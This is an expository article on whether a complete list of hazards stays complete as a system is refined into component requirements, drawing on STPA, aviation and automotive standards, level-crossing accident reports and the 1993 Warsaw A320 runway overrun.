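# Whether a complete list of hazards stays complete when a system is designed in detail

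## Losses, hazards and levels of description

Before building a system, safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out how it could do harm. Several methods of hazard analysis work from the top down. The engineers name the outcomes they want to prevent, then write a short list of dangerous states and argue that any such outcome must pass through at least one of them. Each step of the design turns these states into more specific demands on machinery, software and people, until the short list has become a large body of requirements about circuits, timers and procedures. Engineers of aircraft, railways and chemical plants have long faced the problem of whether these requirements still cover everything. The problem is harder when one of the parts is a trained AI model, because nobody designed that part piece by piece.

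### A level crossing as the example

A railway level crossing, where a road runs across the track, is a simple way to illustrate the terms. A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, in this case a death. Stakeholders choose the losses rather than discovering them through analysis. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that works down from losses through a model of who controls what. In the standard STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept as a loss anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including pollution or a damaged reputation, and ask analysts to write down any losses they leave out on purpose.

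Leveson and Thomas define a *hazard* as a state of the system that would lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. At the level crossing, the hazard is a train and a car being on the crossing at the same time. This need not kill anyone, because the car may get clear in time. In their example of a nuclear power plant, engineers cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise drawing the boundary of the system around the things its designers have some control over. That boundary is hard to draw at a level crossing. *Level crossings*, by the British rail regulator ORR, describes crossings as part of a system wider than the railway, involving train operators, highway authorities and road users.

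Leveson and Thomas exclude from the list both causes, such as a broken barrier, and states that the system must enter to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight or, here, a train being on an otherwise empty crossing. Other authors use the word "hazard" more loosely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for advanced AI, uses the definition "potential source of harm" and notes inconsistencies in how the AI field identifies hazards. Under that definition, the train itself would be a hazard, and a claim to have listed every hazard would mean something different.

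Negating a hazard gives a *safety constraint*, which specifies what the system must do or avoid so that the hazard does not occur. For example, a train and a car must never be on the crossing together.

A *level* is a description of the whole system at one degree of detail, with its own vocabulary. The level used so far contains only trains, cars and a crossing. The next level down has a barrier, a sensor that detects trains and a controller that moves the barrier. Voltages, timers and code appear below that. A *refinement* is a step from one level to a more detailed one that should preserve the properties guaranteed at the higher level. *Decomposition* means dividing a system, or a requirement on it, among parts. The step from the crossing to the barrier, sensor and controller is both a refinement and a decomposition.

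Each part then gets a *component requirement*, which states what that part must do so that, with the other parts, the safety constraint holds. Suppose the sensor must report every train within 1,000 metres. The controller must order the barrier down on that report and keep it down until the train has passed, and the barrier must be down within 10 seconds of the order. The safety argument also depends on *environmental assumptions*, which are statements about the world outside the system. Suppose no train exceeds 25 metres a second, no driver passes a lowered barrier, and any car on the rails clears them within 15 seconds. The last car then enters within 10 seconds of the report and is off the rails by 25 seconds, while the train takes at least 40 seconds to arrive, so the constraint holds. If the operator now runs trains at 45 metres a second, a train arrives after about 22 seconds and can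 hit that car, although the sensor, controller and barrier all still meet their requirements. This could happen in practice, since ORR lists faster and quieter trains, heavier road traffic and more distracted pedestrians among the ways in which conditions at crossings have changed.

### The completeness question

Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, divided what he called the completeness question into two parts: "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He observed that mathematics can sometimes settle it, for instance when someone asks whether a formal design fulfils its specification. Whether the specification was adequate is a separate question. In his view, the common hazard analysis methods HAZOP and FMEA cannot answer the completeness question. In HAZOP, a team takes a description of the system and asks what would follow if each property went beyond its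 intended range. FMEA goes through the ways parts can fail.

Ladkin's remedy was to start with a description so simple that it is almost obviously correct, add detail in almost trivial steps, and prove that each step respects the one before. The question of completeness then applies only to the top description. His group had done this in the 1990s for a mobile-phone protocol, where the top description was a plain queue in which messages come out in the order they went in. He conceded that other systems may not be so easy.

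Even at the top level of description, whether a hazard list is complete depends on two choices, one of which is the set of losses. On 23 November 2019, the barriers at Norwich Road, a level crossing in Norfolk, stayed down after a train had passed. *Near miss between a passenger train and cars at Norwich Road* (2020), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains that the railway calls this a right-side failure, meaning one that is safe but may delay people. Barriers that stay down need not be on the list if death is the only loss, but the list is incomplete without them once the stakeholders count disrupted transport as a loss too.

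The other choice is the vocabulary. In Ladkin's procedure, the analyst writes out all the objects, properties and relations in the chosen description. These define a language, L, and the analyst then examines every accident and hazard event "which can be expressed in L". An event involving something that has no name in L cannot get onto the list, however diligent the team is. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, therefore speak of relative completeness, which means checking a specification against explicit, chosen criteria. They know of no proof that different sets of criteria are equivalent. The criteria also change with experience. Leveson, in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, reports that a set of 26 formal criteria for finding missing, incorrect or ambiguous requirements, drawn up in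 the mid-1980s, had since grown to more than 60. An unchanged specification could therefore pass the old set and fail the new one.

Compiling a short list of hazards is a much more modest task than finding every possible cause of an accident, and it needs a separate assessment. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes how IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of systems with programmable electronics, broke with the earlier aim of finding everything that could go dangerously wrong, an aim "deemed Sisyphean". The standard instead has engineers reduce risk until it is acceptable. It is hard to dispute that the search for every possible cause of an accident is Sisyphean.

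### Two claims, and when the first one carries down

People who call a safety analysis complete may mean either of two things. *Hazard completeness* is the claim that every behaviour leading to a listed loss passes through a listed hazard. *Requirement sufficiency* is the claim that the component requirements and the stated assumptions together guarantee the safety constraint. For the crossing, the second claim has the form

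sensor requirement + controller requirement + barrier requirement + environmental assumptions ⇒ safety constraint.

Neither claim implies the other. The three parts could keep every car away from every train while people died on the crossing in some other way. The list of hazards could also be faultless even if the sensor was useless.

Seater and Jackson, in *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames Applied to a Proton Therapy System*, show how to build up the second claim. They start from a requirement about the world and move it towards the machine in small steps. Each step adds an assumption about the world, which they call a breadcrumb. On the crossing, "no car meets a train" would become "the barrier is down whenever a train is near", with the breadcrumb that drivers stop at barriers. The next step would give "the controller orders the barrier down whenever the sensor reports a train",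 with the breadcrumb that the sensor reports every train that is near. By the end, the requirement refers only to things the machine can sense or do, and the strength of the argument depends on the assumptions made along the way.

Hazard completeness can survive a step down without being argued afresh, on two conditions:

1. Every behaviour at the detailed level has a counterpart at the higher level.
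2. Every detailed behaviour that ends in a loss has a counterpart that ends in a loss too.

Any detailed behaviour *d* that ends in a death has a counterpart *h* at the higher level that also ends in a death. Because the higher-level list is complete, *h* passes through a listed hazard. Therefore *d* passes through one of the detailed states that correspond to that hazard. This conclusion holds only while the hazard keeps its original extent, so if engineers restate it in detailed terms, the new wording must cover every state that the old wording covered.

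Both conditions can fail at real crossings. RAIB's *Derailment of a train at Croxton level crossing* (2008) describes an accident with no counterpart in the example's top-level description. In September 2006 a lorry dislodged a panel of the road surface at Croxton, also in Norfolk. Nine minutes later a train travelling at 87 mph struck the panel and derailed, though nobody on board was hurt. In the top-level description, trains can only move along the track or stand still, and the road surface cannot come loose. Passengers could therefore have died without a train and a car being on the crossing together.

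A failure of the other condition is harder to notice, because a counterpart exists and looks harmless. RAIB's *Pedestrian struck by a train at Pewsey footpath crossing* (2026) concerns a pedestrian killed by a train in February 2025. Suppose the same thing happened at the example's road crossing. The vocabulary has trains and cars but no people on foot, so the counterpart is a train running over an empty crossing, with nobody harmed. Rewording the hazard as "a train and any person or vehicle on the crossing together" closes this gap, once somebody has noticed it. Leveson and Thomas write that later steps of the analysis may uncover new hazards and that the list stays open to revision.

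### When the hazard is on the list and the cause is not

On 24 November 2019, the day after its barriers had stayed down, the Norwich Road crossing failed unsafely. The train detector there applies a low voltage to the rails. The current returns through a fixed connection 1,610 metres away or, if a train is nearer, through its wheels and axles. An approaching train shortens the circuit, and the equipment uses the rate of change to predict when the train will arrive. That evening a film, very probably of crushed leaves, insulated the rails. The railway ran no cleaning train on the line at weekends, and the last one had passed about 57 hours earlier. Most trains on the line were new, had wheels in similar condition, and ran on the same narrow band of the rail.

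According to RAIB, the barriers began their closing sequence when the train was 66 seconds away. When it was 28 seconds away, the equipment stopped detecting its approach. A timer held the barriers down for another 16 seconds, the manufacturer's default setting, and then they rose. Two cars drove across, and the second was clear less than half a second before the train arrived. Network Rail, which owns the crossing, sent a team that evening, which found the equipment "working as designed". In comments released by RAIB (2020), the chief inspector called the installation "a poor piece of engineering" and said a change in the type of train had exposed its weakness.

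This incident does not undermine hazard completeness, because the event that almost happened, a train and a car on the crossing together, was already on the list. The list of causes was incomplete, and the claim that the requirements were sufficient also failed, because it rested on an assumption about wheels and rails that was false that weekend. Hazard completeness has less to cover than requirement sufficiency. A train cannot hit a car unless both are in the same place, which is almost a matter of geometry. Leveson and Thomas can advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten hazards because they exclude causes from the list. Requirement sufficiency has to account for everything that might make a sensor, a timer or a driver behave differently than assumed, and each further level of detail adds more objects that can do so.

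A complete list of hazards is still useful because any cause, foreseen or not, has to act through a listed state. A safeguard that detects the state itself therefore also works against causes nobody foresaw. At British level crossings with full barriers, for example, a train gets a signal to proceed only after a check that the crossing is clear.

### Three ways a gap can open

At Norwich Road, meaning was lost when "a train is near" became "the train's wheels are shortening the circuit". The two are equivalent when the rails are clean. Some such translation is unavoidable because, as Ladkin and Sieker argue, the vocabulary of software does not overlap with the vocabulary of harm. A pattern of bits in memory can hurt someone only through what it causes the hardware to do.

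A level crossing barrier protects people but also adds a danger, because it is a heavy object that comes down on a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996) describes a 1993 accident in Fort Lauderdale, in which a crossing gate came down on the bonnet of a petrol tanker standing in congested traffic, clear of the train's path. The driver may have thought he was already on the track. He drove forward, the train hit the tanker, and he and five other motorists died in the fire. A barrier arm that fell on a cyclist could kill with no train nearby, and that death would not involve the listed hazard at all. Emergency provisions also add dangers. RAIB explains that at some British crossings a signaller can break a seal and raise locked barriers, bypassing the interlocking that normally prevents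 this. After a near miss in October 2025, RAIB's *Near miss at Helpston manually controlled barrier level crossing* (2026) warned managers not to let emergency systems become part of normal working. An early hazard analysis does not cover this much detail. Ladkin and Sieker give the example of a bought-in device with strict temperature limits, which enters the design only after the analysts have finished.

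*Requirements badly divided.* The accident the NTSB was investigating happened at Fox River Grove, Illinois, in October 1995. A school bus had crossed the tracks and stopped at a red traffic light, with its tail about three feet into the path of a train. The railway had to give at least 20 seconds' warning, and it did so in every test after the accident. The road signals took 18 seconds to complete a pedestrian phase and change the lights before showing green to the traffic queued on the crossing, which left between 2 and 6 seconds to clear it. By the NTSB's figures, the driver needed about 4.4 seconds to react and pull clear, and she was looking back towards her shouting passengers. Seven of them died. The state's engineers had mistaken the railway's timer setting, first 30 seconds and later 25, for a guaranteed minimum. People had complained about the short green light before the accident,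 and the state's staff and contractors had checked the signals many times, each time finding that they ran as programmed.

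## How engineers turn a hazard into component requirements

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas derive requirements for an airliner's brake controller from one of the aircraft's hazards. The method, STPA, has four steps. The analysts define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, and look for commands that would be unsafe. Finally, they look for why someone or something might give such a command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

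### From a ground collision to a brake command

The hazard is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas say designers must control deceleration, acceleration and steering to prevent this. They list ten sub-hazards under these headings. Three concern deceleration: too little of it, uneven deceleration that swings the aircraft towards something, and deceleration during take-off after V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely stop. Five concern acceleration, including thrust that continues during a rejected take-off, and two concern steering.

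Engineers invert a sub-hazard to get a constraint. For example, the aircraft must start to slow within a set number of seconds of landing or rejecting a take-off, and at no less than a set rate. The handbook leaves both numbers "TBD". Uneven deceleration must not cause the crew to lose directional control or the aircraft to leave the runway, and the aircraft must not decelerate after V1 during take-off.

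The procedure does not test whether the ten sub-hazards cover the original hazard. A fuel truck that reverses into a parked aircraft arguably fits the original wording, since the two have come too close, but it fits none of the ten sub-hazards. Leveson and Thomas treat the sub-hazards as an optional aid to later modelling, but a team that works only from them omits this case at the first refinement.

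The second step assigns responsibilities to each part of the model. The wheel brakes are at the bottom, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) is above them, and the flight crew is above the BSCU. The brakes slow the wheels on command. The BSCU pulses the brakes in a skid and applies them automatically on landing or in a rejected take-off. The crew decides when the aircraft needs to brake, monitors the BSCU, and brakes manually if it malfunctions. The analysts then use these responsibilities to work out what information each controller needs. To brake on landing, for example, the BSCU has to detect that the aircraft has landed, perhaps from switches that register weight on the wheels.

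The model contains commands, feedback and other information that passes between controllers. Leveson and Thomas note that it typically leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread. An analyst can easily find two conflicting commands in it but will not find a hydraulic line that runs too close to a hot duct.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recognise four ways, and for automatic braking they find six *unsafe control actions*:

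| How the command is unsafe | Automatic braking |
|---|---|
| Not given | No braking on the landing roll, although the crew has armed the system |
| Given | Braking during a normal take-off; too little braking on the landing roll; uneven braking on the landing roll |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Braking that starts too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

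Engineers invert these to get requirements on the controller, such as starting to brake within a set time of touchdown. Each item has a label that links it to the hazards it can lead to. Even the handbook has an error in one of these links. One table links braking during take-off to the sub-hazard of insufficient acceleration, while another gives the number of the sub-hazard about uneven acceleration.

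Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", presumably because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in when it starts or in how long it lasts. But the categories have changed. Thomas records in his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), that early uses of STPA did not include "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after a more systematic search found hazardous commands that earlier analyses had missed.

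An engineer also has to think of the contexts, such as "during a normal take-off", because the categories do not supply them. The handbook does offer one check on the list of hazards. If an unsafe control action leads to none of them, the list may be missing one.

### Context tables

Thomas wanted the search for contexts to rely less on inspiration. He writes a hazardous control action as four items: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command, and the context. A context assigns one value to each of a set of variables, which the analyst derives from the hazards. Three variables with two possible values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, and a person or a program can list them all.

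Thomas's simplest example is a controller for train doors. The hazards are doors that close on a person, doors that open while the train is moving or outside a station, and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency. The variables for the command to open the doors are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. These give eight contexts, which Thomas condenses into five rows of a table. Opening the doors is hazardous whenever the train is moving, and also when it has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. If the train has stopped in an emergency, the doors should open, and opening them too late is hazardous. A second table covers failure to open the doors and adds a variable for whether someone is in the doorway.

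The tables lead directly to requirements. For a given command, let P(c) mean that giving it in context c causes a hazard, N(c) that withholding it causes a hazard, and R(c) that the controller must give it. Safe requirements have to satisfy two conditions in every context:

P(c) ⇒ not R(c)

N(c) ⇒ R(c)

A program can work out R from the tables. If P and N both hold in some context, no R satisfies both conditions, because the controller has no safe option there.

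Thomas analysed a valve in a generalised version of a modern nuclear reactor. Closing the valve isolates a steam generator after a leak, but it also cuts off one of the ways the reactor loses heat. Four variables with two values each gave 16 contexts: whether a tube in the steam generator had ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe was leaking, whether the main steam line was leaking, and whether the other cooling systems were adequate. In seven of these contexts, something had broken and the other cooling was inadequate, so both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven contexts for this valve. Existing controllers for the valve also ignored the other cooling systems. This is only one case study, but it suggests that listing combinations mechanically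 can identify some that experienced people miss.

The listing is exhaustive only over the variables and values that someone chose. Within those, it produces more candidates than there are real hazardous control actions, so the engineers only have to strike out the harmless ones. But it has no rows for a variable that nobody thought of, which is why Thomas says the approach is "not infallible". Ladkin's analysis has the same limit, because he confined it to events expressible in a chosen language.

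A context table for the crossing at Norwich Road would have marked the command to raise the barriers as hazardous in the context "a train is near". It would not have included crushed leaves on the rails, and did not need to, because the leaves were a reason for the wrong command, and engineers look for such reasons in the fourth step of STPA.

### Making the search for causes reviewable

In one of the handbook's loss scenarios, an aircraft has landed but the BSCU still registers it as airborne, so the brakes do not come on. Leveson and Thomas suggest several possible causes: the wheels may skim over water on a wet runway and turn too slowly, a filter may delay the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting readings, or a sensor or switch may fail. The list ends with "Etc.", as do many of the handbook's lists of causes, so the people doing the analysis must supply the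 remaining causes from their own knowledge.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that this step "feels ad-hoc" compared with the one before it. His remedy is to sort the scenarios for each unsafe control action into four classes, according to where in the control loop things go wrong. For braking during a normal take-off, they would be:

| Where it goes wrong | Scenario |
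|---|---|
| Controller | The inputs correctly show a take-off, and the BSCU orders braking anyway |
| Feedback | The aircraft is taking off, but the inputs to the BSCU do not adequately show it |
| Control path | The BSCU does not order braking, but the brakes receive an order |
| Controlled process | The brakes receive no order, but come on anyway |

A chain of yes-or-no questions shows why the four classes cover every case. Suppose the brakes come on during take-off. If they received no command, the problem is in the brakes. If they received a command that the BSCU never sent, the problem is in the path between the BSCU and the brakes. If the BSCU did send the command, its inputs either showed the take-off or did not, which gives the other two classes. A reviewer who knows nothing about brakes can therefore check whether the analysts have considered all four. Thomas gives matching versions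 for commands that are missing, badly timed or of the wrong duration, which makes sixteen patterns.

Engineers then look for a solution to each broad scenario and refine the scenario only if they have not found one, as described in a companion tutorial, Thomas (2024), *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*. Like a safeguard that detects a hazard directly, a solution at this stage also covers causes that nobody has listed. Thomas illustrates the order with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. In the controller class of scenarios, the inputs correctly show that the lander is in the air, but the software shuts the engines down anyway. An obvious countermeasure is to forbid a shutdown without an active landing indication. According to Thomas, the real software had no such requirement, and a safety assessment that concentrated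 on failures had overlooked the gap. The example is persuasive, but Thomas chose it knowing how the mission had ended.

People still have to identify the causes within each class. Thomas's simplest option is to ask experts why the controller would make such a decision, which took less than 15 minutes on one project. The more rigorous option is to look for causes in six parts of a generic controller model, including the controller's responsibilities, operating modes and rules for interpreting inputs. The accompanying list of common causes also ends with "Etc.", so it is open-ended.

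Thomas lists 14 trials since 2016, in fields from nuclear power and spacecraft to cars and software, and reports that every one found critical scenarios and causes that people had previously overlooked. This evidence is limited because the summary is by the inventor of the procedure, and several of the trials are theses from his own university. He does not say how many scenarios each trial found, or how a second team would have done with the old procedure and the same amount of time. A fresh look at a complicated system will probably find something new whatever the method. The trials are reasonable evidence that the earlier lists had gaps, but they cannot show that the new lists are complete. Thomas says that the procedure takes longer to teach and that he does not know whether it takes longer to carry out. He also says the structure could make mathematical proofs of scenario coverage possible.

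### The aviation chain

Developers of civil aircraft commonly follow two industry guidelines from SAE International, both last revised in December 2023. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* covers the development process, and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* covers the safety assessments that accompany it.

*Elaboration of Safety Requirements*, by Forsberg, Mårbring Isaksson and colleagues, describes the process under the previous edition, ARP4754A. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment of the whole aircraft, in which they consider what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong, and classify the result by severity. A preliminary aircraft safety assessment then sets safety requirements and gives a first indication of whether the planned architecture can meet them. The engineers repeat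 both stages for each system, such as the flaps. Once they have built the systems, they use the final system and aircraft safety assessments to check that the result meets the requirements. Alongside these assessments, they use common cause analysis to check whether parts that are supposed to be independent really are. The aircraft-level assessments were added later. *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, an article by the requirements-tool vendor Jama Software, describes them as filling a gap in the original 1996 standard.

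Severity determines how strict the requirements are. Under the European certification rules that Forsberg and colleagues cite, a catastrophic failure must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. In their example, wrong control of an aircraft's flaps would be catastrophic, and the objective is to keep its probability below 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. A single computing lane can achieve a rate of about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, so the designers need at least two independent lanes. They choose one lane to command the flaps and another to monitor the first.

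This choice creates new requirements. Each lane must be able to put the computer into a safe state without the other, and communication between the lanes must not compromise their independence. The developers must also build both lanes to the strictest of five levels of rigour, because nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate for design mistakes. The original hazard assessment could not have included these requirements, because the design had no lanes yet. Forsberg and colleagues have the engineers add them to the system specification.

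They developed their method after an earlier project in which the engineers failed to validate assumptions about the software at the preliminary stage. This led to a common-mode problem, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent parts. Safety engineers caught it only at the final assessment.

Forsberg and colleagues derive their requirements with fault trees, diagrams that work back from an unwanted event through combinations of causes. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012), a report that predates his thesis of the same title, Thomas objects that a fault tree records only what the analysts already thought of and gives them no way to check that they found every cause. For example, a tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system omitted the possibility that the system displays an alert and the air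 traffic controller does not notice it. Forsberg and colleagues do check for completeness, but only by whether the requirements capture the dependencies and assumptions in the tree and the design concept, so the check will not catch a cause that is missing from both.

SAE International presents ARP4761A as a systematic assessment process and adds that other processes "may be equally effective". It does not promise in the published scope that a team following the guidelines will find every hazard.

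### Cars and railways

Car makers use ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Suppose a brake controller could brake hard without a request. In the hazard analysis, engineers combine this malfunction with driving situations, such as a motorway with a lorry close behind. They rate each combination by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. From this they derive a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement on the vehicle. In this example, the vehicle must not brake hard without a request. A *functional safety concept* then specifies what must happen to achieve the goal, such as detecting a false request and releasing the brakes, and assigns this to elements of the architecture. A *technical safety concept* specifies how to do it, with particular sensors, time limits and backup circuits.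 Engineers derive the hardware and software requirements from the technical safety concept.

ISO 26262 asks reviewers to confirm that the analysis covers the hazardous events completely, but provides no test that would settle the matter. It also limits the subject from the start, because its hazards come from malfunctions. A car may brake for an overhead sign because its camera works as designed and the design is not good enough. That case belongs to a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), which explicitly allows for dangerous scenarios that nobody yet knows about and aims to reduce them. (Trained components have further standards of their own.)

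In the European railway standard EN 50126-2 (2017), what counts as a hazard depends on where the system's boundary lies, so a cause of a hazard at one level may be a hazard at the level below. For the company that runs a level crossing, the hazard is a train and a car on the crossing at the same time. One of its many possible causes is a train detector that reports no train when one is near. For the detector's supplier, which controls what the detector reports but not the cars, that failure is the hazard.

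The rule means that "a complete list of hazards" refers to something different at each level. The supplier may have a complete list for the detector, but that list is only part of the operator's list of causes. Combining all the suppliers' lists would not complete the operator's list either, because some causes come from how the parts interact. In the Fox River Grove collision, the railway's warning equipment and the road signals each did what their owners had set them to do. The railway standards recommend combining checklists from past experience with creative methods such as brainstorming, but they claim only that this makes the team more likely to find all the significant hazards.

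### Requirements that start at the bottom

Some requirements arise during software development and either cannot be traced directly to a higher-level requirement or specify behaviour beyond it. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, calls these *derived requirements*. SAE International refers developers of airborne software to DO-178C.

Suppose the programmers of the brake controller find that the wheel-speed signal is noisy and decide that the software will average it over the last fifth of a second, although nobody above them asked for this. The decision is sensible, but averaging delays the signal, and the handbook lists a filter that delays wheel speed as one possible cause of a late touchdown indication. The programmers cannot tell from the software requirements whether the delay matters, because that depends on the length of the runway, the other means of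 slowing the aircraft and how soon the crew would notice. The people who carry out the system safety assessment can judge this.

DO-178C therefore requires developers to pass derived requirements back to the system processes, including the safety assessment. Ordinary tracing is not enough, because it can confirm that something at a lower level implements every higher-level requirement, and this remains true after the programmers add the filter. The filter has no requirement above it, so nobody at the higher level has reason to look at it unless the programmers report it.

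This feedback is needed because a design decision can add a cause that did not exist at the time of the first safety assessment. The other procedures also include feedback to earlier steps. Under ISO 26262, if engineers discover a hazard during system design that no safety goal covers, they return it to the hazard analysis. In STPA, if an unsafe control action matches no hazard, the analysts go back to the first step.

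The feedback is usually a new cause of a hazard already on the list, as the leaves were at Norwich Road. The averaging filter can make an aircraft stop too late, but that hazard was already listed, so the assessors only have to redo the argument that the requirements are sufficient, accounting for the filter's delay. DO-178C does not claim that the list of hazards is complete, since it takes the system requirements and the level of rigour as inputs.

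The feedback also depends on people recognising a derived requirement when they write one. A programmer can easily trace the filter requirement to "detect touchdown", which looks like a valid parent. The requirement then no longer counts as derived, so the safety assessors never see it.

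## Requirements that lose their meaning when reworded

An aircraft's computers detect a landing only through switches on the landing gear and sensors on the wheels, so an engineer has to replace the words "on the ground" with a condition on those signals. If that condition differs slightly from actually being on the ground, the aircraft may do the wrong thing even when the programmers implement the condition perfectly.

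### Maintaining intent

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) sets out a few principles found in software safety standards across industries. The second is that the "intent of the software safety requirements shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition." A separate principle is that the software must satisfy its requirements. A program can pass a test of a detailed requirement even if that requirement no longer means what the one above it meant.

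Hawkins, Habli and Kelly explain in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* that the intent of a high-level requirement is what its writer meant, including its "implied semantics". Writers often leave a lot unstated, sometimes on purpose. For example, a requirement to warn the pilot may become a requirement to display a warning. The software can then display the warning exactly as specified, but on a cockpit panel so busy that the pilot does not notice it.

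In theory, engineers could prevent this by putting all the necessary information into the top requirement. Hawkins and colleagues consider this impossible in practice, because later design decisions create a need for more detail, which nobody can know until someone has made those decisions. For example, an engineer who writes "use reverse thrust only on the ground" cannot say how far a shock absorber must compress if nobody has yet chosen shock absorbers as the evidence of a landing.

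The argument is convincing about detail, but it doesn't justify stating the purpose vaguely. Before anyone chose a sensor, the author could have written that reverse thrust must be available within two seconds of the wheels touching the runway.

Hawkins and colleagues want the safety case to argue, at every level of the software design, that the required behaviour is equivalent to the behaviour required one level up. They describe this as very challenging. Their template for a safety argument has a place for the claim at each level, but the engineers must supply the evidence.

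### Specification, world and requirement

In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave expressed the relation between a requirement and a specification in a short formula (Seater's co-author is a different Jackson):

S, W ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which describes the world as the stakeholders want it to be. S is the specification, which describes what the machine does with the signals it receives and sends. W is a set of facts about the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and W together.

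The formula has the same form as requirement sufficiency, with the component requirements as S, the environmental assumptions as W and the safety constraint as R. As in Seater and Jackson's method, only R can mention things the machine cannot sense or do, such as trains, runways and people, so W must include the facts that connect R to S.

The formula does not test whether R is a full statement of what people want.

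### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

The aircraft had three ways of slowing down on the runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reverse thrust could be catastrophic in flight, so the designers locked both until the aircraft was on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions for each device and the times at which they began to work:

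| Device | Condition for use | Time after the right gear's first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots | Fully extended after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed | Began to move after 12 seconds, full reverse thrust after 14 |
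| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main landing gears are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer works out | Began to work after about 13 seconds |

Compressing one shock absorber takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. Secondary accounts differ on these details. Hawkins and colleagues, for instance, give over 12 tons on each gear, about twice the official figure. The official report is inconsistent about the brakes. In its description of the system, the 72-knot condition does not apply to them, but in its account of the flight, they could not operate until the wheels reached 72 knots. In both versions, the brakes worked only if the wheels were already turning fast.

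Another crew had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the Lufthansa crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. In his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, Ladkin explains that the extra speed protects against a sudden loss of lift. If that loss doesn't happen, the wings still carry much of the aircraft's weight over the runway. The crew also banked right against a crosswind, and the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

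The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they did not work, and he asked his colleague for help. Four seconds after the first contact, the reverser levers were at full, also with no effect. The left gear touched down at 1,525 metres, nine seconds after the right. The spoilers and reversers then unlocked, but only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

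Here, "touched down" means that a switch on the shock absorber had closed. The commission took the time of the left gear's touchdown from the flight recorder, which registered the switch closing. Six seconds earlier, the nose wheel was already on the ground and the aircraft was banked by less than one degree. The left tyres may therefore have been running lightly along the runway for some time before the switch closed. The aircraft was probably on the ground in the ordinary sense before it met the software's definition.

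The Jackson and Zave formula shows where the argument failed. The requirement on the reversers has two halves:

- If the aircraft is in the air, the reversers stay locked.
- If the aircraft is on the ground, the pilot can use them.

The first half depends on both shock absorbers being compressed only when the aircraft is on the ground, which was true at Warsaw. The second half depends on the converse, that both are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground, which was false for nine seconds during that landing.

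Hawkins and colleagues give the high-level requirement as not deploying these devices until the aircraft is on the ground, and call it valid. The Warsaw flight satisfied its literal wording, because nothing deployed in the air. An aircraft whose reversers never worked would satisfy it too. The designers obviously also wanted the devices to work after landing, but the requirement omits this. A condition stricter than "on the ground" therefore meets the requirement as worded, but can be unsafe because the aircraft also has to stop. This is a good reason to ask for equivalence between levels, as Hawkins and colleagues do, although the formula requires only that the specification and the facts imply the requirement.

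The designers gave the spoilers a second way to unlock, through wheel speed. It was a weak backup in these conditions, because both alternatives required a signal from both landing gears, and a left gear that barely touched the runway could prevent both from being met. The same storm brought the wind that led the crew to bank and the water on which the tyres could slide without turning. The weight condition was also partly circular. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes and needed less than 13 tonnes on its wheels, but according to the commission the wings produced too much lift to allow even that until the aircraft had slowed to an airspeed of 136 knots. The spoilers would have removed much of that lift, but under this condition they could not unlock until the wheels were carrying enough weight.

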